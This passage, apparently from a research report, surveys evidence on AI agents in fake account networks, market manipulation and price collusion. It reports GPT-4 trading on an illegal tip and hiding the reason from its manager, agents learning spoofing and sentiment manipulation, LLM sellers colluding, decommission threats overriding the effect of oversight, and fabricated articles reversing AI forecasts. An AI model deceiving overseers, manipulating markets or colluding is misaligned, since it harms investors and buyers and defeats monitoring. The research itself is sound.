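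Checking flagged accounts by hand doesn't solve this either. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) flagged 66.1% of 174,458 accounts on a platform for AI agents as puppets, and a manual check of 200 of them confirmed 94%. Nobody reports checking the unflagged accounts, so the number of missed puppets is unknown. The signal that flagged the most accounts was a run of posts less than a second apart, which shows that a program was posting but not that several accounts had the same owner. Repeated content across accounts is better evidence of shared ownership. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found one identical post, an attempt to create cryptocurrency tokens, 2,411 times under 136 agent names on Moltbook.

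Investigators could compare their lists of known networks to estimate how many they have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose a platform finds 20 networks, outside researchers independently find 15, and five are on both lists. The platform therefore found a third of the researchers' networks. If it also found a third of all networks, there are about 60 in total, and about 30 remain undiscovered.

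The estimate is too low if both groups search the same easy places, and it fails if they exchange tips, as they often do. Anthropic, for example, found the Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigators behind All Eyes on Wagner.

### Why most alarms can be false

Catching more networks usually means accusing more innocent people. Suppose 1% of a platform's million accounts are coordinated, and a detector catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 9,500 coordinated accounts and 19,800 innocent ones, so only 32% of the flagged accounts are coordinated. Even a 2% error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones because innocent accounts outnumber coordinated ones 99 to 1.

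| Coordinated accounts | Share of these caught | Share of innocent accounts flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 2% | 29,300 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2% | 20,930 | 5% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 5,990 | 83% |
| 1% | 80% | 16.6% | 172,340 | 5% |

The third row shows why researchers choose strict cut-offs. Most of the accounts they flag are coordinated, but half of the coordinated accounts go undetected. The last row uses the error rates from the harder to detect of the two quiet campaigns in *TeleTwin*. It is only an illustration, because those rates come from Telegram channels rather than individual accounts. Still, no platform could delete accounts based on flags with error rates like these.

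Human reviewers can catch many of the false alarms, but checking 29,300 accounts at ten minutes each would take nearly 4,900 hours. Reviewing whole clusters is faster, but a reviewer who misjudges a cluster may remove hundreds of innocent people at once.

### Genuine campaigns look coordinated because they are

Some false alarms would remain even if the software measured coordination perfectly. The largest coordinated group that Pacheco and colleagues found on one day before the 2018 US midterms was 404 accounts that had posted through an app. The app sent President Trump a message calling for stricter gun laws whenever someone died from gun violence. People may sincerely support a cause and let software post for them. Pacheco and colleagues stress that their method identifies coordination, not intent or authenticity.

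In a harder case, one of the 11 groups in the study by Elmas and colleagues posted an identical appeal for a ceasefire in Gaza, which linked to a campaign by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organisation. The organisation had promoted the campaign openly, but the accounts had written almost nothing else and reposted a great deal, so the researchers suspect that a network of bots may have joined in. A real campaign can attract fake supporters without its organisers knowing, and removing everyone who posted the appeal would also punish real supporters.

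Most of the 11 groups engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals, and only three produced the widely shared misleading claims. Checking claims would not reliably identify fake networks, however, because they can also promote true stories.

In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) describe accounts from the 2019 British election as coordinated but sensibly do not call them inauthentic, because their data could not establish whether the accounts were genuine. To show that accounts are inauthentic, an investigator needs evidence of false identities or common control, such as invented biographies or shared logins. Platforms hold most of this evidence, so they have an advantage over the detectors in *TeleTwin*, which had only public messages.

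### A blind test on a working platform

An independent body could test both Meta's claim and the objection to it by planting networks of AI-run accounts on a real platform. It would recruit volunteers who agree to encounter some of these accounts, as in the persuasion experiment proposed earlier. The accounts would make only true statements about a harmless local issue. The body would keep a sealed list of them, and the platform's investigators would not know when the test was running, how many networks there were or what they were discussing.

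The planted networks should differ in size, in how often they post and in the model they use. The test should also include some periods with no planted network, and genuine campaigns whose members have agreed to take part, such as a petition drive by a residents' association. Otherwise a team could score well by flagging everything that looked organised.

The investigators would submit the accounts they would remove, and the date they first suspected each one, before anyone opened the list. The independent body would then publish the share of planted networks found, how long it took to suspect them, and the number of genuine campaigners accused. Outside researchers could search the public posts at the same time, and comparing their results with the investigators' would show how much the platform's private records help detection.

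Testing a detector on 20 networks would be enough to show that it misses most networks, but not to prove that it is nearly perfect. A detector that misses 14% of networks still has about a 5% chance of finding all 20. The quiet networks should therefore make up a large part of the test, because *TeleTwin* suggests that detection is most likely to fail on them.

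## Whether agents can move prices with false news and fake demand

A lie about a company can make money within minutes, which leaves investigators far less time than the weeks they may have to find a fake network before an election. Operators can deceive a market by publishing false news, by having fake accounts talk up an asset they plan to sell, or by placing orders and trades that make demand look stronger than it is. Fraudsters did all of this long before AI agents existed, and it is still unclear how much agents add.

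### Three false reports that moved the stock market

| False report | How it started | Largest move | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions at the White House, 23 April 2013 | Hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account | Dow Jones index down 0.98%; S&P 500 companies lost $136.5 billion in value | About five minutes |
| Explosion near the Pentagon, 22 May 2023 | Someone posted a fake picture, probably made with AI | S&P 500 down about 0.3% | A few minutes |
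| 90-day pause in US tariffs, 7 April 2025 | Someone apparently misread a television interview | S&P 500 companies gained $2.4 trillion in ten minutes | Gains gone within another 23 minutes |

After the hacked tweet, the S&P 500 fell and recovered in about five minutes, according to Jamaica Observer's *Stocks briefly drop on fake bomb tweet* (2013). Newsday (2013) reported about five seconds, which is less plausible because the tweet appeared shortly after 1 pm and prices were back to normal by about 1:13. According to Carrier Management (2013), the fall triggered stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a share once its price drops to a set level, while firms that normally stand ready to buy withdrew their offers.

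*Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, by Karppi and Crawford, explains that the speed of events and the secrecy of trading algorithms make it difficult to prove whether programs that read the news started the fall. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet retreat*, recalls that the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted a similar crash less than a year earlier. Cascio expected Twitter bots to spread a story that hackers had planted, but the actual crash took only one tweet from a trusted account.

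The Pentagon picture first appeared on Facebook. It reached millions of people through Twitter accounts such as those of the Russian state network RT and the financial site ZeroHedge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). An analyst told AFP that trading machines had probably picked up the fake picture.

The tariff report moved far more money. White House adviser Kevin Hassett had avoided saying on television whether President Trump would pause his new tariffs. NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* (2025) traced the false version of his answer to an X account with about 1,100 followers, which posted it at about 10:11 am. An account with more than 850,000 followers soon repeated it. NBC News reported that at about 10:14 the business channel CNBC mentioned the claim while trying to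 explain why prices were rising, so the price rise that the claim had helped cause also helped spread it.

The ten minutes in which shares gained $2.4 trillion began at 10:08. Either someone had posted the claim by then, or prices had started to rise for another reason. The Associated Press' *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets before White House denied it* (2025) notes that several accounts posted identical messages, which might suggest coordination. But Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) attributes the claim to one person's mistake, and finance accounts often copy each other's headlines.

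The White House denied the report after about 20 minutes. By 10:41 the gains had gone, and the S&P 500 closed down 0.2%, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. Two days later Trump did pause most of the tariffs for 90 days, though not those on China, and the index rose 9.5%. The false report described something plausible that would be worth trillions if true, so the traders who believed it were not foolish.

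All three reports concerned the whole American market, which many people watch, and officials quickly denied them. A false story about a small company could last longer, because fewer people follow its shares and the company may take hours to deny the story.

A forger can still make money when prices recover quickly. With perfect timing, a $10 million bet would have gained about $98,000 in 2013, $30,000 in 2023, and more than $700,000 in 2025, when the S&P 500 rose over 7% (Roberts, 2025, *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*). But none of these cases needed AI agents, and a thousand agents might have been less convincing than the Associated Press's own account.

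### AI models that read the news

Agents could matter more as targets of false news than as sources of it. If investors let language models read the news for them, a forger has to deceive the models instead of people. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, invented one news article per question and showed it to models that were forecasting share prices. In each of the five models tested, the fake article reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts it contradicted. A genuine article in the same position changed forecasts only a third as often. When asked to identify fabricated articles, the models flagged the fakes, but also nearly half of the genuine news.

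The effect was smaller when a system had to find the article itself. The researchers rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from published descriptions and added the fake article to the archive they searched. Both systems found it in about 90% of runs. One reversed 33% of its stock forecasts that had opposed the article, and the other reversed 41%. A simpler system found the article in only 17% of runs but also reversed 33%, so some of the reversals were probably ordinary variation between runs.

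The owner of a deceived system might not notice, because the system's average accuracy barely changes. A forger who guesses which way a price will go is sometimes right, and the system's prediction is then right too.

A changed forecast does not always lead to a different trade. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, cites a test in which 69% of fake news items reached an agent's decision but only 26.7% changed what it traded. Neither experiment shows how far a real price would move, which depends on how much money is traded on the decisions of agents that read the same fake news and react in the same way.

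### Fake accounts that talk up an asset

In a pump-and-dump scheme, the holders of an asset praise it until the price rises, then sell to the people they have convinced. Bots have helped with this for years. *Cashtag Piggybacking* (Cresci, Lillo and colleagues, 2018) studied 9 million tweets about American shares and found coordinated groups promoting low-value companies. Of the accounts that posted suspicious tweets, detection software classified 71% as bots. *Charting the Landscape of Online Cryptocurrency Manipulation* (Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues, 2020) examined Twitter accounts that shared invitations to cryptocurrency groups on other platforms. More than 56% were bots or accounts that Twitter had suspended. The fox8 network later used ChatGPT for similar work.

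These studies show that bots promote assets, but not that the promotion raises prices. *Market Manipulation and Suspicious Stock Recommendations on Social Media* (Renault, 2017) comes closer to showing an effect on prices. When Twitter activity about a small company was unusually heavy, the company's share price typically jumped that day and fell back over the next week. A pump-and-dump scheme would produce this pattern, but a rising price may also attract posts.

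Recent enforcement cases still centre on people. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged seven people over trading in shares of China Liberal Education, a small company, and seized about $214 million. They alleged that promoters had posed as investment advisers to win victims' trust online. That September the US Securities and Exchange Commission suspended trading in QMMM Holdings, a Hong Kong advertising company, because unknown people had been recommending its shares on social media. AI agents could take over the fake advisers' work of talking to each victim. This may be more profitable than using them to post in large numbers, since AI persuades far better in conversation than through social media posts.

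In October 2024 Truth Terminal, an AI-run X account supervised by its creator, Andy Ayrey, endorsed a new token called GOAT. The token's total value passed $1 billion the following month and later fell by more than 90%. Buyers knew that an AI ran the account, and the novelty probably explains much of the demand, so a network of AI accounts posing as people could not count on the same result.

An agent might also learn to talk up prices without being told to. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), a trading agent learned by trial and error in a simulated market built from real Nasdaq orders. Its only goal was profit, and it could choose the mood of social media posts that a language model wrote for it. Another program traded on the mood of these and other posts. The agent learned to post whatever led that program to trade in its favour,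 and its average daily profit rose by about 50%, from roughly $533 to $803.

The result is weaker than the percentage makes it look. Profits varied so much that the $270 gain has a standard error of about $200, assuming the 180 trials in each condition were independent. The program the agent exploited also followed a fixed rule, so it could not learn to ignore the posts.

### Feigned orders and trades

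Traders often read many waiting buy orders as a sign that a price will rise. A spoofer exploits this by placing orders that they intend to cancel before anyone can accept them. Spoofing is illegal in the United States.

In *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022), an agent rewarded only for profit discovered spoofing by itself in a simulated market. Byrd then trained a program to recognise spoofing and used it to steer the agent away from it. The agent still made a profit, though a smaller one.

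Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, worked out the conditions under which an algorithm that finds the most profitable strategy would learn to spoof. They checked these conditions against Nasdaq data from April 2023. For every stock they considered, an algorithm would learn to spoof if its owner had a certain tolerance for the risk of holding shares. According to the model, spoofing would have been profitable on a real exchange, but the researchers did not observe real algorithms doing it.

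Manipulation through completed trades looks harder to learn. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026), a learning agent found a profitable strategy in a simplified market at moderate volatility. When volatility was set from real Microsoft data, neither the agent nor a method given the market's exact rules made a statistically significant profit, because random price movements were far larger than any gain.

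Language models may behave differently from agents trained only for profit. In the simulated sessions of *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), two current Claude models given lawful trading tasks triggered no alerts for feigned orders, and one refused to design any. This is limited reassurance, because the tasks were lawful. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to perform, traded on an illegal tip in most runs and usually hid the reason from its manager.

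Simple programs have been enough to fake demand in real markets. Gotbit, a company that traded cryptocurrencies for clients, used bots to trade tokens between accounts it controlled, which made the tokens look popular. Its founder, Aleksei Andriunin, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2025, and the company agreed to forfeit about $23 million.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as a public estimate of its probability. Someone may therefore want to move the price even at a loss, for example to make a candidate look likely to win.

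Prediction market prices can stay distorted for longer than the share prices described above. For *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money. The effects on prices had partly faded after 60 days but were still visible. Markets with more traders were harder to move.

Cheats can also tamper with the evidence that decides a bet. In November 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, said that someone had made an unauthorised change to its map of the war in Ukraine. Bets on the real-money site Polymarket depended on that map. Whoever made the change needed access to the map but did not need a network of agents.

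Manipulators could also exploit AI forecasters. Zhang and Stadie also tested fake articles on questions from Polymarket, its rival Kalshi and a forecasting benchmark. When the two rebuilt systems ran their own searches, they reversed 63% and 74% of the political forecasts that had opposed the fake articles, but only 22% and 26% of such forecasts about sports. The experiment shows that the forecasters are vulnerable, but the researchers did not place bets or measure prices, so it does not show whether fake articles would move the markets.

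### Rumours about banks

A false rumour about a bank could do more lasting damage than one about a share. Banks lend out most of the money they take in, so if enough customers withdraw at once, even a sound bank can run out of cash.

Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023 and had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning, when regulators closed it. Social media helped spread the alarm, but the alarm was justified because the bank had announced heavy losses on its bonds and about 94% of its deposits were uninsured.

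*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) found that banks with more exposure to Twitter before the crisis lost more of their stock market value during it, even after accounting for the banks' losses and uninsured deposits. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used payments data to identify runs on 22 banks, caused mostly by a small number of large depositors. If large depositors drive runs, an operator would gain more by frightening a few finance directors than by reaching thousands of households.

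The best-known estimate of the effect of AI-made rumours comes from two British organisations, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper. In February 2025 they reported showing 500 people in the UK AI-made headlines and memes suggesting that customers' money was not safe. A third said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27% somewhat likely. The organisations combined these answers with average deposits and advertising prices to estimate that £10 of advertising could move up to £1 million.

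That estimate is probably much too high. It assumes that people would do what they say in a survey, although many would first look for other reports or ask the bank. If each customer held £10,000, the advertisements would have to persuade 100 people to empty their accounts for 10 pence each. A national scheme also protected deposits of up to £85,000 at the time, so most households had little reason to rush to withdraw their money.

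False rumours can still bring customers to a bank branch. In 2019 WhatsApp messages claimed that Metro Bank was about to fail, and customers in west London queued to empty their safe-deposit boxes, though the bank survived.

### Linking trades to agents

Most of the evidence that AI agents can manipulate markets comes from simulations, while the real cases described here mostly involve people and simple bots. Public price data cannot provide the missing real-world evidence, because it does not show which orders came from the same trader.

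Spoofing is easier to study with more detailed records. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) used data on individual orders from cryptocurrency exchanges and estimated that 31% of large orders could have worked as spoofing. Fabre and Challet could not tell how many traders intended it. Cartea and colleagues cite a study of the Korean stock exchange that also had trader identities and found that spoofers made substantial extra profits.

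Regulators would need records like the Korean ones, along with a list of the accounts that AI agents control and the agents' logs. They could investigate a promotion by checking what the promoters held before and after their posts. They could look for fake orders by measuring how often an agent cancels orders just after trading in the opposite direction. They would have to compare that rate with the rate for ordinary dealers, who cancel most of their orders for legitimate reasons.

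For false news, investigators could check the logs to see whether an agent had read the false story before it traded. They could then rerun the decision with and without the story. Ren and colleagues report that leading models repeat a decision on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time, so investigators would need many reruns. If an agent bought in 90 of 100 reruns with the story and in 20 of 100 without it, the story would very probably have caused the purchase.

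## Whether trading and pricing agents collude or fail together

Agents could harm buyers and investors just by pursuing their owners' profit, even if no one tries to deceive the market with false news or fake orders. Sellers' agents might learn to keep prices high, which is tacit collusion. Traders' agents might all sell at once because they run on similar models.

### When undercutting does not pay

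Suppose two shops sell similar products and set their prices every week. Each earns C a week if both charge a high price, but only N if both compete hard. A shop that undercuts the other earns D that week, which is more than C, but it may hold back if it expects the other to respond by competing hard from then on.

The choice depends on how much the shop cares about later profits. Economists express this as a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1, so that a dollar next week is worth δ dollars now. Keeping the high price forever is worth C/(1 − δ). Undercutting once and then competing forever is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as good if

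δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

If D is 8, C is 5 and N is 2, the threshold is 3/6, or 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the high price is worth 50 and undercutting is worth 26, so a patient shop has no reason to cheat. With a discount factor of 0.2, keeping the high price is worth 6.25 and undercutting is worth 8.5, so the shop gains by undercutting.

The shops can collude without communicating, but both must be patient enough, and each must notice when the other cuts its price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a shop notices a price cut only with probability ρ, the patience threshold rises to (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)). If shops miss half of all cuts, the threshold in this example rises from 0.5 to about 0.67.

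Researchers often measure the outcome with a profit-gain index, (average profit − N)/(M − N), where N is each seller's profit under ordinary competition and M is what each would earn if a monopolist set both prices. The index is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 at the monopoly profit. If M is 5 in the example and the shops earn 4 on average, the index is 0.67. A high index does not show what keeps profits high.

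### Programs that learned to punish

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) was the first to show clearly that pricing programs can learn such strategies by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table that scores every possible price in every situation. It tries prices, at first mostly at random, and adjusts the scores based on the resulting profits. Two of these programs chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous period's prices. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. Across a wide range of learning settings, their profit-gain index was between 0.70 and 0.90.

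To test whether these profits came from bad learning, the researchers waited until the programs had settled and then forced one to undercut the other. The other cut its price in the next period, and in most cases both returned to the old price within five to seven periods. Undercutting lost money in more than 95% of cases. When the programs had no memory and so could not punish undercutting, their profits were only a little above the competitive level. Adding sellers weakened the effect but did not remove it. The index fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

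However, the programs learned very slowly. With typical settings, they took about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years for a shop that changes its price every hour. Prices started to rise much earlier, but few firms would let a program experiment on their customers for even a fraction of that time.

### Traders that hold back

A similar thing can happen among traders. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates speculators who know what an asset is worth and profit from the gap between its value and its price. Heavy trading closes the gap, so the speculators would earn more as a group if each traded less. Q-learning programs playing the speculators learned to trade less in two ways.

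One was punishment, which arose when random orders from other traders hardly disturbed the price and many investors paid little attention to the asset's value. The programs could not see each other's orders, but a surprising price could mean somebody had traded too heavily. After a large enough surprise, both programs traded aggressively for about two periods, which reduced both their profits. Punishment kept the index at about 0.75 and profits about 10% above the competitive level. When the researchers hid past prices from the programs, the index fell to zero.

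In noisier markets, the programs traded cautiously because of a shared learning bias that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". If a large order lost money through bad luck, a program gave that kind of order a low score and stopped using it, so the score stayed wrong. When good luck made a large order profitable, the program kept using that kind of order and its score gradually became accurate. Over time the programs abandoned large orders, which is also what a cartel would want.

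A trader with a better program could exploit this excessive caution. The researchers think that firms would avoid better programs, because rivals would copy them until nobody made much profit. That is hard to believe, because firms have raced for speed on stock exchanges despite the same prospect. The simulated traders also used identical programs, which needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle.

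### Language models that set prices

Language models do not need this long training, because the text they learned from already includes a great deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used, for 300 periods. Each agent saw recent prices, its own sales and its own profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention cooperation or identify the competitor as a machine.

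The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One included a reminder not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and the other included a note that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but the first version led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A regulator reading either version would probably find nothing wrong with it.

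Fish and colleagues then tested whether the agents kept prices high to avoid a price war. They reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence warning against price wars. The agent set substantially higher prices than it had with its original plan. The researchers report that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

Agents can also avoid competition by selling different goods. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that could sell several goods divided the market among themselves without being told to.

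### Auctions with and without messages

Human cartels usually talk, so *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when sellers' agents can message each other. Five sellers and five buyers, most of them GPT-4.1 agents, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. The researchers ran ten sessions with messages between sellers and ten without.

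Sellers who could exchange messages tried to coordinate more often, and their asking prices stayed above $90 and became more alike. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without. But the sellers together earned less with messages, about $451 compared with $613 without. Both earnings figures are very uncertain.

The sellers earned less with messages because they sold less. The averages imply roughly 43 sales with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. If the sellers had traded every lot at $90, they would have earned $1,500. With messages, they therefore looked like a cartel but did not earn a cartel's profits. Buyers were still worse off than in a working market, because many sales that would have benefited both sides never happened.

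Pressure from above had a stronger effect on prices than messages did. When a note from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers with poor profit margins, the average price rose to $96.26. A warning that an overseer was reading the messages lowered it to $86.24. With both, the average was $96.16, so the threat almost completely cancelled the effect of oversight.

### Whether anyone enforces the cartel

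Economists call high prices collusive only if sellers sustain them by punishing anyone who undercuts the others. Tran and Yu (2026) tested for this punishment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by, for example, 10%, and compared its rival's response with what the rival did in the original market. A seller that only maximises its current profit also responds to a rival's price cut, by cutting its own price about 0.3 to 0.4 times as much, so they looked for a larger response that made undercutting unprofitable.

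The Q-learning sellers passed this test, responding with price cuts 1.3 times as large as the rival's. Of nine language-model pricing agents that the researchers had not trained or told to punish, only the GPT-5.2 agent punished a rival's cut. It matched cuts in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Several other agents wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated. None of the untrained trading agents punished a rival unless the researchers had told it to.

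Many high prices came from simple habits instead. For example, multiplying every amount of money by ten should not affect a sensible seller, but it changed the results for six of the seven pricing agents the researchers tested this way.

Tran and Yu also trained small models to set prices, some against a rival that copied their last price and others against a rival that often undercut them. When each agent then competed against a copy of itself, both groups charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But the agents trained against the copying rival ignored a 10% price cut, so undercutting them was profitable. The agents trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut, and in four of nine training runs this made undercutting unprofitable. The two groups had the same profit-gain index, although a newcomer could safely undercut only the agents trained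 against the copying rival.

These results weaken the evidence that language models punish each other. Fish and colleagues found that an agent's price tends to follow its competitor's earlier price, as it would if agents rewarded and punished each other. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent that considered only current profit and so had no reason to punish. However, Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, their sessions were at most half as long as Fish and colleagues', and two of the eight GPT-5.2 sessions ended while prices were still falling. Their test could also have missed a strategy that punishes only repeated cheating.

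Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers whatever goes on inside the agents. That is true while the prices last, but prices that agents keep high out of habit are more likely to fall when a determined competitor arrives. Agents that punish price cuts could make that competitor give up.

### Agents that differ, and agents that bargain badly

Most of these experiments paired nearly identical agents, but real competitors may use different models, data and instructions. Keppo and colleagues varied these one at a time, using an open-weight DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. They ran each market ten times for up to 1,000 periods and set an agent's patience through its instructions.

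| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees the other's past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A patient agent and a patient agent on a smaller model | 21% |
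| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between agents weakened collusion, and the threshold formula predicts this for differences in patience and data. Model size was an exception, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Adding a third seller raised prices further, and prices fell only with four or five sellers. Fish and colleagues also report high prices when firms used different pricing agents, so using models from several companies may not be enough to protect buyers.

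Firms may also remove some of these differences. A firm that wants higher profits has a reason to make its agent patient and to give it competitors' prices, which are easy to collect from many online shops. The experiments are therefore most worrying for markets with two or three sellers and visible prices, such as some airline routes, and much less worrying for markets with many sellers.

Some apparent collusion may be poor bargaining. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, in which people traded knowing only their own costs or values. Smith's traders quickly approached the price at which supply equals demand. Struski and colleagues replaced them with 11 buying and 11 selling agents and ran ten sessions of five trading rounds with each of three models. The competitive outcome was six trades at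 $2.00.

| Traders | Spread of prices around $2.00, first round | Spread, fifth round | Share of possible gains achieved, fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 11.8% | 3.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 72% |

None of the models did as well as people, and the smallest did best. The GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers one cent at a time and ran out of time before agreeing, so they averaged only two to four trades per round. Agrawal and colleagues had treated one-cent price changes as a possible signal between colluding sellers, but here buyers made them too. Struski and colleagues conclude that high prices and tiny price steps are weaker evidence of collusion than researchers usually assume.

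Aldridge recalls that in a 1993 study, programs that made random offers but could not trade at a loss did almost as well as people. Advanced models had surprising trouble with a task that random offers can nearly solve, although the markets in the two studies were not identical. If agents like these traded in real markets, the most immediate harm might be missed trades.

### How similar agents move a price

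Agents built on similar models can also harm a market without influencing each other. If they react in the same way to the same news, many of them will make the same trade, which is called herding. Collusion, by contrast, requires agents to react to each other over many periods.

Even a small similarity between funds' decisions can put much more pressure on a price. Suppose 100 funds each buy or sell $10 million of a share, and each is equally likely to do either. If they decide independently, most orders cancel out, and the typical gap between purchases and sales is about $100 million. If the correlation between any two funds' decisions is only 0.1, the typical gap is about $330 million. If all the funds make the same decision, it is $1 billion.

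Experiments described earlier found that forecasts from different companies' models tend to be wrong in the same direction, but nobody has shown how far this carries over to real orders. Funds give their agents different data, instructions and risk limits, which could make their orders less alike. Leading models also often give different answers when asked the same question twice, which adds some random variation.

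Ren and colleagues point out that vendors can update a hosted model after a firm has tested it, so the firm may be trading with a version it hasn't approved. If many funds use the same hosted model, one update could change all their agents on the same day.

### The flash crash of 2010

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-documented case of trading programs failing together. According to a joint report by the US securities and derivatives regulators, a fund company used a program to sell 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This increased trading volume, so the first program sold faster.

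In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Trading was heavy, but hardly anyone was willing to keep the contracts. The exchange's systems then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

The programs involved had different owners and did not share a model, and each did roughly what its owner had designed it to do. The crash therefore shows that a harmful feedback loop can arise even when traders use different programs. It is little evidence about language models, because they usually take seconds or longer to decide and would be too slow to pass contracts around as these firms did. A slower loop, in which agents read about a fall, sell, and then read about the further fall they caused, seems more plausible, but researchers have not documented one in a real market.

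### Warnings from financial authorities

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike in a crisis. It also said trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and take steps to make it more likely. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across countries, reported in October 2025 that these authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked comparable data. Both bodies were describing risks they wanted to monitor rather than failures they had found.

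American bank regulators have moved more slowly on agents. Ren and colleagues report that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency replaced their main guidance on financial models in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI, which they called novel and rapidly evolving. An agent that can place orders therefore falls outside the new guidance. The European Securities and Markets Authority, by contrast, holds investment firms fully responsible for trading algorithms they get from other companies.

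### A law about agreements

Calvano and colleagues note that competition authorities typically pursue explicit agreements between firms. If two agents keep prices high only by watching each other's prices, investigators may find no meeting, message or promise. In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) makes a related objection to the study by Dou and colleagues, asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement.

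Brown's objection is partly about terminology, and a cautious trading program clearly has not broken a promise. But buyers pay the same high price whether or not two managers met to arrange it.

The law also has good reasons to require more evidence than a high price. Every sensible seller takes its competitors' prices into account, and a court can hardly order a firm to ignore them. The experiments by Tran and Yu add to the difficulty because they show that identical prices can come from punishment or from habit. A rule against high prices alone would therefore penalize some firms whose agents had merely learned badly.

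Prosecutors have more grounds for a case when firms share information or an AI supplier. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords, concerned information sharing among competitors. Dou and colleagues compare a common AI supplier to the hub of a wheel that connects firms with no direct contact. Daniel Glad, a senior department official, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", so firms cannot assume that delegating pricing to a model protects them.

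### The evidence from live markets

Almost all the evidence on collusion by AI agents comes from simulations. Keppo and colleagues explain that firms have only recently begun to let language models set prices, so there is little public data. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools, according to Fish and colleagues, but none of these examples shows collusion.

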